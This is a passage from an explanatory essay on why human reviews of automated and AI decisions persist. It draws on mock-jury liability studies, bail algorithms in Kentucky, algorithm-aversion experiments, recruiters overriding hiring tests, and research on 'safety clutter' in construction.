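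The participants may have been reasonable, since someone who looks twice has made more effort, and over thousands of patients a second look may well find more bleeds. But the experiment gave them no evidence that it does. In the heart-sound trial, judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help its participants resist a failing AI. A hospital could adopt double reading for legal protection without knowing whether it helps patients. Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-jury research at Brown University, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist still misses something.

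An earlier experiment by Bernstein's group varied what the AI had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
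|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

The AI acts here as a second reader. When it also missed the bleed, the radiologist's protection from blame rose by about 6 points, which could be due to chance. That protection fell by about 19 points when the AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed.

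Taken at face value, these figures mean that an AI that catches more bleeds can give a radiologist less protection from blame. If the AI flags a share *s* of the bleeds that she goes on to miss, her average protection is 6·(1 − *s*) − 19·*s* points, which falls below zero once *s* exceeds 24%. An AI that never found anything would protect her better in front of a jury than one whose correct warnings she sometimes dismissed. But a good AI would also help her find many bleeds, which would keep many of those cases from reaching a jury.

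Radiologists who used the old mammography software dismissed many of its marks, and any dismissed mark that turned out to be a cancer could become evidence against them.

The effect of error rates complicates the claim that a review protects against blame regardless of how well it works. Participants became more lenient once they learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, so performance figures affect blame when people have them. Nobody told participants in the double-reading experiment how many bleeds a second look usually catches. Jurors would probably give a second look less weight if a patient's lawyer showed that the hospital's own audit had found second looks useless, though neither experiment tested this. If so, the protection depends partly on people not knowing how well the review works, and an organization that relies on it has a reason not to measure how many errors its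 reviews catch.

Both experiments used invented cases, because most real malpractice claims settle out of court and the rest take years. Reading about a case is also very different from hearing expert witnesses at a trial and then deliberating with eleven other jurors. The results are better evidence of how ordinary people assign blame than of what a court would decide.

### When a reviewer approves what she thinks is wrong

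A review that protects an organization can still leave its reviewer exposed. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *q* that an output is wrong. If she follows a wrong output, she receives blame *a*. If she overrides a sound one, she receives blame *b*. Her expected blame is *q·a* if she approves and (1 − *q*)·*b* if she overrides, so a reviewer who cares only about avoiding blame overrides only if:

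*q* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If *b* is nine times *a*, the threshold is 90%. A reviewer who is 80% sure that an output is wrong still approves it, because the expected blame is 0.8*a* for approving and 1.8*a* for overriding.

Her employer would want a much lower threshold. In the earlier example, a missed fault cost ten times as much as a wrong override. With those costs, an organization would want her to override whenever *q* exceeded 1/11, or about 9%. Whenever her doubt is between 9% and 90%, she approves an output that her employer would want her to reject. More training in spotting errors would not change this, because she has already spotted them.

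Few people care only about blame. Allegheny County's call screeners often overruled their tool even when they needed a supervisor's signature to do it. The ratio of *b* to *a* also depends on the output. When an AI flags a scan for a possible bleed, a radiologist who accepts a false alarm orders an unnecessary test, and few patients sue over that. If she dismisses a real bleed, most jurors may side against her, so a ratio of nine to one is plausible.

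When the AI clears a scan, the risks are reversed. The radiologist can be sued for accepting a wrong all-clear, while a false alarm of her own does her little harm, so she has reason to override the AI on a slight suspicion. Fear of blame makes her order more tests whether the AI flags a scan or clears it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the mock-jury experiments, told Penn State that such pressures discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then endure the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays for them. A reviewer who fears blame will therefore approve the AI's output automatically only where approval looks like the safe choice.

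### The same treatment with and without an AI's support

Following an AI's advice may also protect a doctor from blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts. Their analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors.

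Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

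Tacconelli and colleagues mainly compare doctors who accepted the advice with doctors who rejected it. But a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also departs from normal practice, which could bring blame by itself. Grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effect of rejecting advice from the effect of departing from normal practice.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
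|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Among American adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, even though the treatment and the harm were the same. German doctors gave the agreement even more weight when the dose was unusual, but the difference for the standard dose could be due to chance. German adults gave doctors credit for the AI's agreement when the dose was standard, but the difference for the unusual dose could be due to chance.

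Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would punish doctors for following unusual AI advice, but all three groups rated accepting such advice about the same as rejecting it. The table readily explains the Americans' ratings, since a doctor who accepts the advice gains the AI's support but loses the protection of normal practice.

The benefit was less than one point on a seven-point scale, and even the lowest-rated decision scored above the midpoint. The experiment used a single cancer case and an AI that the hospital had already adopted for routine use. Its German doctors worked at academic hospitals, so they may differ from the experts whom courts appoint. Still, the results suggest that a doctor who doubts a conventional recommendation takes a personal risk by rejecting it that she would avoid by accepting it.

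### A tool that asks for reasons only when officials disagree

The design of a form can also make disagreement harder. Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases officials should look at and what action to consider. The campaign group Privacy International reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

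Let *e* be the burden of writing an explanation, measured in the same units as blame. An official who wants to avoid both rejects a recommendation only if *q* exceeds (*b* + *e*) / (*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are both 1, the threshold is 50% without the explanation. It rises to 75% when *e* is 0.5, and when *e* is 1 or more, the official never rejects a recommendation, however sure she is. The written explanation may also raise *b*, because it gives a supervisor something to criticize later. Asking for an explanation of every decision would add *e* to both choices and return the threshold to 50%, but officials with a backlog might paste in the same sentence each time.

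Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International considers this another push toward accepting recommendations, but a hesitant official may find it easier to reject one if she can still change her mind.

The Home Office describes the tool as much more modest, according to ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on a request for documents. The ministry told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation triggers no action until an official enters it in another system. The ministry also said that a person reviews every recommendation that leads to a decision affecting a migrant. This assurance is important because data protection law is stricter about decisions that machines make alone.

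Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about which decisions IPIC influences. Privacy International found references to deportations and bail conditions in the training materials. The Home Office replied that IPIC only helps to decide which case comes next and doesn't recommend whether to grant bail or an application. The regulator accepted this, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold information, not on whether officials were reviewing the recommendations properly. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, lists IPIC among the systems that the Home Office is trying out or using.

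Requiring an explanation only from officials who reject a recommendation may deter careless rejections, but it also discourages justified ones. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, most judges' overrides made the results worse, and having to give a reason might have prevented some of the careless ones. The Home Office could find out which effect is larger by having experienced staff recheck a random sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations. The absence of targets doesn't settle the question, because officials can still favor accepting recommendations when that is easier.

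### How a recommendation changed bail in Kentucky

Albright's study of bail in Kentucky is the best evidence that protection from blame can change real decisions. Kentucky already had an algorithm's predictions when it added the algorithm's recommendations, so their effects are easier to separate there than in most places, which introduce both together.

A court officer scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about criminal history. The officer then phoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money bail to be released. The judge could hear whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the score. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. Judges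 could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright compares two theories of the law's effect. In the first, a recommendation matters only because it tells judges about risk, so the law would change nothing, since judges could already hear the risk level. In the second, a recommendation also reduces the blame judges face for a release that goes wrong, so the law would make them more lenient toward low- and moderate-risk defendants.

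An example shows how the second theory works. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or facing a new arrest if the judge releases him without money bail, and a 50% chance of staying in jail because he can't pay if she demands money. She rates the harm to herself as 1 if he stays in jail and 4 if a release goes wrong. Her expected harm is 0.5 if she demands money and 0.8 if she releases him without it, so she demands money. If the recommendation halves the blame for a bad release, her expected harm from releasing him falls to 0.4, and she lets him go although her opinion of him has not changed.

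The data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law took effect, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail. Afterward, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 points more likely to receive lenient bail. The gap had been 6.5 points before the law, when judges already heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and the second group already had more felony convictions. The 6.2-point increase is a first estimate of the effect.

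That estimate may be slightly too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk to estimate how often they had considered it before. The law recommended the same thing on both sides of that cutoff, so any gap there came from the risk label. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points. This is an increase of 30% to 40%, since 16% of defendants just above the cutoff received lenient bail.

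Albright also examined people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see without an algorithm that these people were low-risk, yet the share given lenient bail still rose from 66% by about 15 percentage points.

New information about risk is therefore a poor explanation for most of the change. Reduced blame is a good one. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature" (*Who decides?*, 2025). But the study did not measure blame, and other explanations also fit. Judges may have thought that elected lawmakers were entitled to set bail policy. They may also have followed the recommendation because, as with the Home Office tool, they had to give a reason only for overriding it.

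The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites reports of New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a defendant given low bail went on to kill, and a district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail decision had not matched the risk assessment.

Protecting Kentucky's judges from blame may have improved their decisions. McKay points out that judges may be harsher than is good for defendants or the public because only their mistaken releases come to light. Being able to put some of the blame for a bad release on a recommendation could offset that pressure. Albright cites an estimate that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could reduce jail populations by 42% without increasing crime, which suggests that judges elsewhere had been jailing many people unnecessarily. However, Albright measured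 how often Kentucky's judges were lenient, not whether the people they released came to court or were arrested again.

When following a recommendation protects officials from blame, their decisions move toward it, so the value of that protection depends on who writes the recommendation and why. Kentucky's lawmakers wanted fewer people in jail and set their cutoff at 14 points, whereas a cutoff of 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice. By contrast, at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains people facing deportation, release rates fell by half after the agency's algorithm stopped recommending release, according to a 2024 study that Albright cites. The algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendation may account for only part of the fall.

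## Professional identity and the claim to judgment

Professionals often follow a machine's recommendation because they fear blame, but they may also overrule it to protect their standing. A judge or doctor who accepts every recommendation gives people little reason to think her own judgment matters. Members of a profession can therefore want to keep the review, and to keep overruling the machine, whether or not doing so improves decisions.

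In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described how professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognized right to control a kind of work. Clergy, neurologists and psychiatrists, for example, have all claimed the treatment of personal problems. An automated system that reads scans or predicts crime also challenges a profession's jurisdiction, even if nobody loses a job.

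Reviews help professions defend their jurisdiction. If a radiologist must sign every report, patients and hospital managers know whose judgment counts, and technicians and software suppliers can't issue reports themselves. Experts can also use meetings about a machine's output to display their judgment, as the drug company's product managers did.

Real skill can support the same kind of power. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a state-owned industrial monopoly in France. Rules governed almost everything in its factories except machine breakdowns, which only the maintenance workers could fix. These workers could decide how and when to make repairs as long as they seemed to follow the rules. Pääkkönen and colleagues expect human discretion to accumulate in the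 same way wherever people are unsure how to apply an algorithm.

A loan officer may insist on reviewing a scoring model's decisions for several reasons. She may fear for her job, overestimate her own ability, or know things about applicants that are missing from the model's data. A job guarantee would ease her fear, and a record of her past overrides might correct her overconfidence. If she has useful knowledge, the bank should want to keep it. But if she mainly wants to be the person who decides, she may keep defending the review even when her job is secure and the model has been proven more accurate.

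### Clinical and statistical judgment

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether predictions are better when an expert weighs the facts of a case in her head (clinical judgment) or when a formula combines them the same way every time (statistical judgment). Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed 20 studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reported that experts did worse at tasks including clinical diagnosis than simple linear models, which multiply each fact by a fixed weight and add up the results. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a later analysis of 136 studies of health and behavior, which found formulas about 10% more accurate on average.

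Practice changed much less than the evidence did. In a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues list the explanations scholars had offered for such resistance: people wanted perfect forecasts, believed that an expert would learn from experience while a formula would not, or thought that formulas were dehumanizing and could not account for individuals or qualitative information. Most of these explanations were based on anecdotes.

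Some experiments suggest that expertise itself makes people resist formulas and algorithms. In one from 1986, people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that experienced forecasters used an algorithm's advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Experts' standing is hardly at stake in an experiment, so overconfidence seems a likelier explanation than a wish to defend their jurisdiction.

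Outside the laboratory, professionals may have good reason to worry about their reputations. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. But the Americans and Germans who judged the cancer doctor in Tacconelli and colleagues' experiment often gave the doctor credit when an AI agreed.

### Losing faith in a better forecaster

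Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. To find a cause, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to act as university admissions officers. Participants used information such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

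One group of participants saw how accurate the model had been on 15 predictions, another saw how accurate they had been themselves, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. All participants then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine their bonus.

Among people who saw both sets of forecasts, the model's were off by an average of 23 percentile points and the participants' own by 27. In another task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and human ones, and 610 of them saw the model do better, but this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence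 in it, while seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

These participants were mostly students and online workers, who had no professional status to protect. In one experiment they chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it. A doctor who abandons a program after one bad mistake may therefore be reacting as most people would. Participants did bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's predictions rather than their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm would replace, but they made this comparison across separate experiments and treat it with caution.

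### Overrides as the price of adoption

In later experiments, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its predictions. In one, they asked 288 people to predict high school students' scores on a mathematics test and told them that a model's predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentile points. Only 32% chose to use the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points and 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions.

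The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose a model they could not change. About 71% chose it when they could adjust its predictions by up to 10 or 5 points, and 68% when the limit was 2 points. Those with the 2-point limit moved the predictions by an average of 1.3 points. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to think it better than themselves, and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

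In the first two experiments, groups that could make limited adjustments also made smaller errors overall, because fewer people fell back on their own predictions. Suppose the average error is *H* for people's own forecasts and *M* for the model's, and people's adjustments add *d* to the model's error. Let *s*₀ be the share of people who use a model they can't change, and *s*₁ the share who use one they can adjust. Allowing adjustments then reduces the average error if:

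*d* < (*H* − *M*)·(*s*₁ − *s*₀) / *s*₁

If 47% of people use the model when they cannot adjust it and 70% use it when they can, as in the second experiment, allowing adjustments does more good than harm unless they waste more than a third of the model's advantage. An organization can therefore benefit from allowing some harmful overrides if this gets more people to use a better system, and limiting the size of the overrides keeps the harm small.

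The argument applies only where people could otherwise refuse the system. If a bank can make every loan officer use its model, both shares are 100% and the right side of the formula is zero, so any error the officers add only makes the forecasts worse. Small adjustments also don't protect against the model's serious mistakes. With a limit of 2 points, a prediction that is 40 points off is still at least 38 points off after review. The review is close to ceremonial as a check on the model, even though it improves the forecasts by getting people to accept the model.

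The participants were again students and online workers. A surgeon who cares about her authority might find a 2-point adjustment insulting.

### Recruiters who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses records from 15 companies to study recruiters' decisions. The companies hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. Turnover was expensive because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged recruiters to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

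The test contained useful information. Using its staggered rollout across sites, the researchers found that workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often recruiters hired against the ratings. Suppose six green applicants, three yellow ones and one red one apply for two jobs, and the recruiter hires a green applicant and a yellow one. She passed over five green applicants for the yellow one, which counts as five exceptions. Hiring the red applicant and a yellow one would have produced the maximum of 14, so her exception rate is 5/14, or 36%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

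Among the 445 recruiters, those who overruled the test more often made worse hires. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people she hired stayed about 6% less time. At sites where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, the test's benefit was less than half as large as at an average site. If recruiters overruled the test only when they had relevant information it didn't capture, those who overruled it most should have made the best hires.

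Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these recruiters sacrificed length of stay to get more productive workers. They had output figures for about a quarter of the workers, and those hired by exception-prone recruiters were no more productive. Among applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month and who were hired later, green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants chosen ahead of them, and yellow applicants about 12% longer.

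The companies did not record job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. However, declined offers are less likely to explain the results, because the results were similar when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs.

The study is good evidence that these recruiters overestimated their judgment on average, but it can't show whether they were defending their standing. Overconfidence or favoritism would produce the same figures. The recruiters did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private knowledge may be more useful in complex jobs, and cite research in which experts reviewing scientific proposals recognized quality that quantitative measures didn't capture.

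### Following the machine in appearance

Researchers who watch people at work can learn more about their motives. In *Algorithms in practice*, the sociologist Angèle Christin compares web journalism with criminal justice and finds that in both fields, what algorithms actually did differed from what they were supposed to do. Journalists and legal professionals limited the algorithms' influence by stalling, gaming them or criticizing them openly.

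*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) describes a courtroom where judges effectively ignored defendants' risk scores. The judges saw the scores as a way of monitoring their discretion and as a threat to their professional skill. This is closer to a defense of jurisdiction than anything in the experiments, because the judges objected to what the scores did to their role.

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts in 2022 and 2023, and watched bail hearings in one of them. Most hearings opened with what Esthappan calls a "ceremonial nod", in which the judge announced that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. Judges cited the score when it supported what they wanted to do. When it didn't, they said they were ruling "despite" the score and added a brief comment about the case. One judge admitted using scores to justify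 releasing someone a victim wanted locked up. The judges gained the authority of a scientific tool while keeping control of their decisions.

Some of the judges' reasons for departing from the scores were substantive. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia refused to impose the strictest conditions on a 62-year-old who had a high score because of a long criminal history but was charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. She also detained a defendant with a low score because he had used a high-capacity gun magazine, which the tool did not count. Both decisions may have been right, but interviews and observation can't establish that. Another judge said he relied on the score most when he had no time to read the file, which is when he was least able to notice if it was wrong.

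Professionals may ignore a tool for reasons other than protecting their authority. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool the state introduced in 2020, and concluded that distrust of the tool could not explain this.

Pretending to cooperate can also backfire. *Make way for the algorithms*, a study led by Stella Pachidi, follows the sales department of a large telecommunications company for two years. Its roughly 100 account managers knew their business customers personally and took them to lunches and sporting events. The company then brought in data scientists, whose algorithms identified sales opportunities from past records. The account managers disliked this approach but pretended to use it, which the study calls "symbolic conformity".

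*Wrenching changes* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2020) reports that the data scientists also put on a performance, hiding how little the account managers used the algorithms and telling senior managers that the new approach was a great success. Senior managers believed them, adopted the technology fully and eventually made the account managers redundant. Neither group had produced real evidence about which approach sold more. If the account managers had openly refused to use the algorithms, the company might have had to compare the two approaches.

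Not every profession resists automation. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* reports ten months of fieldwork at an online clothing retailer, where each buyer chose the stock for one segment, such as plus-size women's denim. A new algorithm made better plans when it could choose across several buyers' segments, for instance by finding masculine styles that would sell to women. The company began to reconsider how it divided the buyers' work instead of confining the algorithm to the old divisions. But the company already employed more than 100 data scientists, so its staff were probably more used to such changes than most.

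### When professionals are right to object

A profession's objection can be both self-interested and correct. American radiologists had a stake in who read mammograms when their professional body opposed Medicare's payment for detection software. Later comparisons supported its doubts. Professionals may also have information that a system lacks. Allegheny County's call screeners did, and apparently so did the few judges who improved on the mid-Atlantic court's algorithm.

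Some tools are hard to use well because they don't explain their results. In 2022, Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues published a study of radiologists using AI in three departments of an American hospital. The AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first impressions, with no explanation of why. Only one department consistently took these results into account, and its radiologists had developed ways of checking the AI's conclusions against their own. Radiologists in the other two could follow a result they did not understand or set it aside, and setting it aside was defensible because they were responsible for the diagnosis.

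The evidence that a tool is accurate can also be weak. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Lebovitz's group on developers who test medical AI against imperfect answers and then overstate its performance. If the "correct" answers in a test all come from one doctor, a program that copies all her answers, including the mistakes, will get a perfect score, and a colleague who catches those mistakes will appear wrong.

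Kawakami and colleagues reviewed research on AI tools in social work, home health care and schoolteaching, and drew on their own fieldwork in these occupations. They conclude that developers often misunderstand what the workers do, and then evaluate the tools in ways that favor the AI. In child welfare, for example, developers judged tools by measures that did not match the decisions social workers made. A tool like Allegheny's could predict removals from home well but still be a poor guide to whether a particular call needed investigation. Some social service agencies have withdrawn risk tools after frontline workers objected.

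This synthesis is by researchers who want workers to have more influence over AI, and it does not measure how often workers' objections are right. But it adds that occupations differ in power. Judges can ignore a risk score, while home health aides and teachers often have to use the tools their employers choose, and may get the blame when those tools fail. Whether a profession keeps its role in reviewing automated systems can therefore depend on its power rather than on whether the review is useful.

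### Telling a defense of status from a defense of quality

Professionals will usually say they are protecting patients, defendants or customers, and they may believe it. An organization can learn more from what they do under different conditions.

An organization can start by sorting overrides by the reason given. Judge Garcia cited the gun magazine, a fact the tool lacked, but she also discounted a long criminal history, which the tool had already included. If overrides based on new facts improve results and the others do not, the organization has evidence of real expertise and a reason to limit overrides to cases where the reviewer has a fact the tool lacks. Courts would still need a way around the selective labels problem to measure the results.

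Poor results from overrides could mean that reviewers are defending their status or that they are overconfident. Showing reviewers the results of their own past overrides may help to separate the two explanations. A reviewer who had only misjudged her ability should override less often once she sees that most of her changes did harm. This test is imperfect, since Dietvorst and colleagues' participants stayed confident in their own judgment after seeing their errors.

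A more revealing test separates a professional's information from her right to the last word. A hospital could ask doctors to record what they know about a patient before the system makes its prediction, and let the system use it. If this proves more accurate than the doctors' overrides, a doctor who objected only because the system lacked information should be satisfied. A doctor who still insists on deciding last may be defending her status, although she may also have legal duties or doubt that the system can handle an unusual case.

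An organization could also vary the audience by having forecasters submit changes privately for some randomly chosen products and present them at a meeting for the rest. A forecaster who knows that a large customer is about to leave should lower the forecast either way. If she makes many more changes when colleagues are watching, and the extra changes do not improve accuracy, she is probably making them for her colleagues to see.

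## Why adding a review is easier than removing one

Some managers defend particular reviews out of fear, and some professionals do so out of pride. But a review can also survive when nobody much wants it, because organizations readily add procedures and rarely remove them.

When an automated system makes a public mistake, people expect the manager in charge to respond. She can order a new review in an afternoon and announce it the same week, and other people then do the work. If 400 employees each spend three minutes a week on the new step, it uses about 1,000 hours a year, but no employee loses enough time to bother arguing. A manager who later cancels the step saves each of them three minutes a week, which few will notice, but if another mistake follows, everyone will know who cancelled it.

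### A step that is worth dropping, but not for the manager

Suppose those 400 employees check letters that an AI system writes to customers. Their time costs the company $50,000 a year. The check lowers the yearly chance of a serious error, which would cost $1 million, from 10% to 8%. If an error occurs while the check is in place, the manager suffers embarrassment that she would pay $10,000 to avoid. If it occurs after she has dropped the check, she may lose her job, which she values at $200,000.

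| Expected cost per year | Keep the check | Drop the check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $50,000 | $0 |
| Serious errors | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Total for the company | $130,000 | $100,000 |
| Blame for the manager | $800 | $20,000 |

Dropping the check would save the company $30,000 a year but expose the manager to blame equivalent to an expected loss of $19,200. Four out of five of the errors she would be blamed for would have happened even with the check, but nobody could tell which ones.

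Let *q* be the chance of a serious error without the check and *r* the chance with it. Let *D* be the manager's blame for an error after she drops the check, *K* her blame for one while it is in place, and *s* whatever she personally gains from the saving. If she considers only her own interests, she drops the check only if:

*s* > *q·D* − *r·K*

Proof that the check catches nothing would make *r* equal to *q*, and the right side would fall only from $19,200 to $19,000. Evidence therefore hardly helps her unless it also lowers *D*, which happens only if the people who would blame her know about the evidence and accept it. The company could lower *D* by having senior managers sign the decision jointly. It could also make every new review expire after a year unless someone shows that it works. An expiry date alone would do little, because a nervous manager can renew a review as easily as she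 ordered it.

In *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), 18 representatives of contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies in Australian construction discussed safety procedures that achieve little. One regulator said that companies may keep old policies because they fear being held to account if they change them and an accident follows.

Blame may not be the only cause. In experiments, people who are asked to improve something tend to add parts and overlook what they could remove. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, found this tendency when people made patterns symmetrical or edited summaries. It was stronger in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, so a manager who asks a chatbot how to prevent the next incident may get a longer list of steps. The effect varies, however, and Juvrud,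 Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, only partly confirmed the original findings. Participants in such experiments also don't risk their jobs by removing something. But people remove more when the instructions mention removal, so it could be useful for incident reports to include a question about which existing steps to drop.

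### Safety clutter

In 2018, Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues, who study workplace safety, named the result of all this adding "safety clutter". Safety clutter is the accumulation of procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make work safer. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish activities meant to manage safety from the prevention of injuries. They argue that these activities are primarily a performance, though one that may also prevent injuries.

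Clutter builds up in three ways, according to the 2018 work summarized in *Safety clutter* by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues. Duplication means that several activities do the same job. A worker at one American building site described three meetings that began at 6:25 and delayed the start of work until 9:25. Generalization extends a rule beyond the situations it suits, as when office staff have to follow protocols for dangerous field work. Over-specification turns a simple precaution into a long procedure, such as an online hazard form that takes 45 minutes.

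Reviews of automated systems can be duplicated, applied too broadly, or made too detailed. After a chatbot gives a customer bad medical advice, a company might require both its lawyers and its doctors to approve medical answers, then extend the rule to answers about opening hours, and then give the reviewers a 60-item checklist. Applying a review too broadly can also weaken it where it used to work. *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020) describes companies that required permits for dangerous jobs and then for every job. Workers became quick at filling in the forms and stopped treating the fifth of jobs that were dangerous differently from the rest.

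The 2018 account was mainly theoretical. Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, then at Griffith University in Australia, reported in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* that the organizations his group studied asked for no evidence before adding a safety activity but demanded strong evidence before removing one. He called the result a "ratchet effect". Raheemy and colleagues later held long discussions with 29 construction safety experts and spent about 200 hours observing 11 sites. They showed that experienced people can recognize and describe safety clutter, but they did not measure whether the activities prevented injuries.

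### What happened when a building project banned a safety card

*Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) reports a field trial that comes closer to testing the value of one such activity. The trial studied the "Take 5" card, on which construction workers tick boxes and list hazards before starting a task. About 80 people worked on the project in all. After three months of observation, managers enforced the cards, then made them optional, banned them, and made them optional again.

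Workers completed an average of 101 cards a day when the cards were enforced and about 10 a day when they were optional. A researcher watched how carefully they treated their tools, surroundings and colleagues, and found no difference between the phases. Workers sometimes changed their plans after seeing a site or talking to a colleague, but the researcher never saw anyone do so because of a card. Many filled in their cards before they reached the site, and one offered to do a card "blind".

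Almost everyone thought the cards helped somebody else. Experienced workers said the cards were good for novices, and people doing ordinary jobs said they were good for dangerous ones. But most experienced workers had learned from mentors, and people doing the dangerous jobs didn't find the cards helpful. A survey on whether the cards were useful could therefore have found broad support from people who had never benefited from one.

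During the ban, one crew filled in cards anyway because it faced a risky, unfamiliar job and wanted protection from blame. On another day, heavy pipes fell from a crane in an incident involving the same crew, and site managers told the crew to start using the cards again. The accident doesn't show that the ban caused it, but it does show that a safeguard may be restored before anyone can tell whether it was needed. In a related trial, reducing written permits increased the demand for cards, as managers told workers to put extra effort into them because no permits would cover the workers after an accident.

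The trial covered one project, and the researcher who judged the workers' behavior knew which phase of the trial they were in. It was also too small and short to measure serious injuries or what novices might learn over several years. It is still good evidence that the cards did not change how these people worked, and the cards were supposed to prevent accidents by changing that.

### When a procedure becomes proof of compliance

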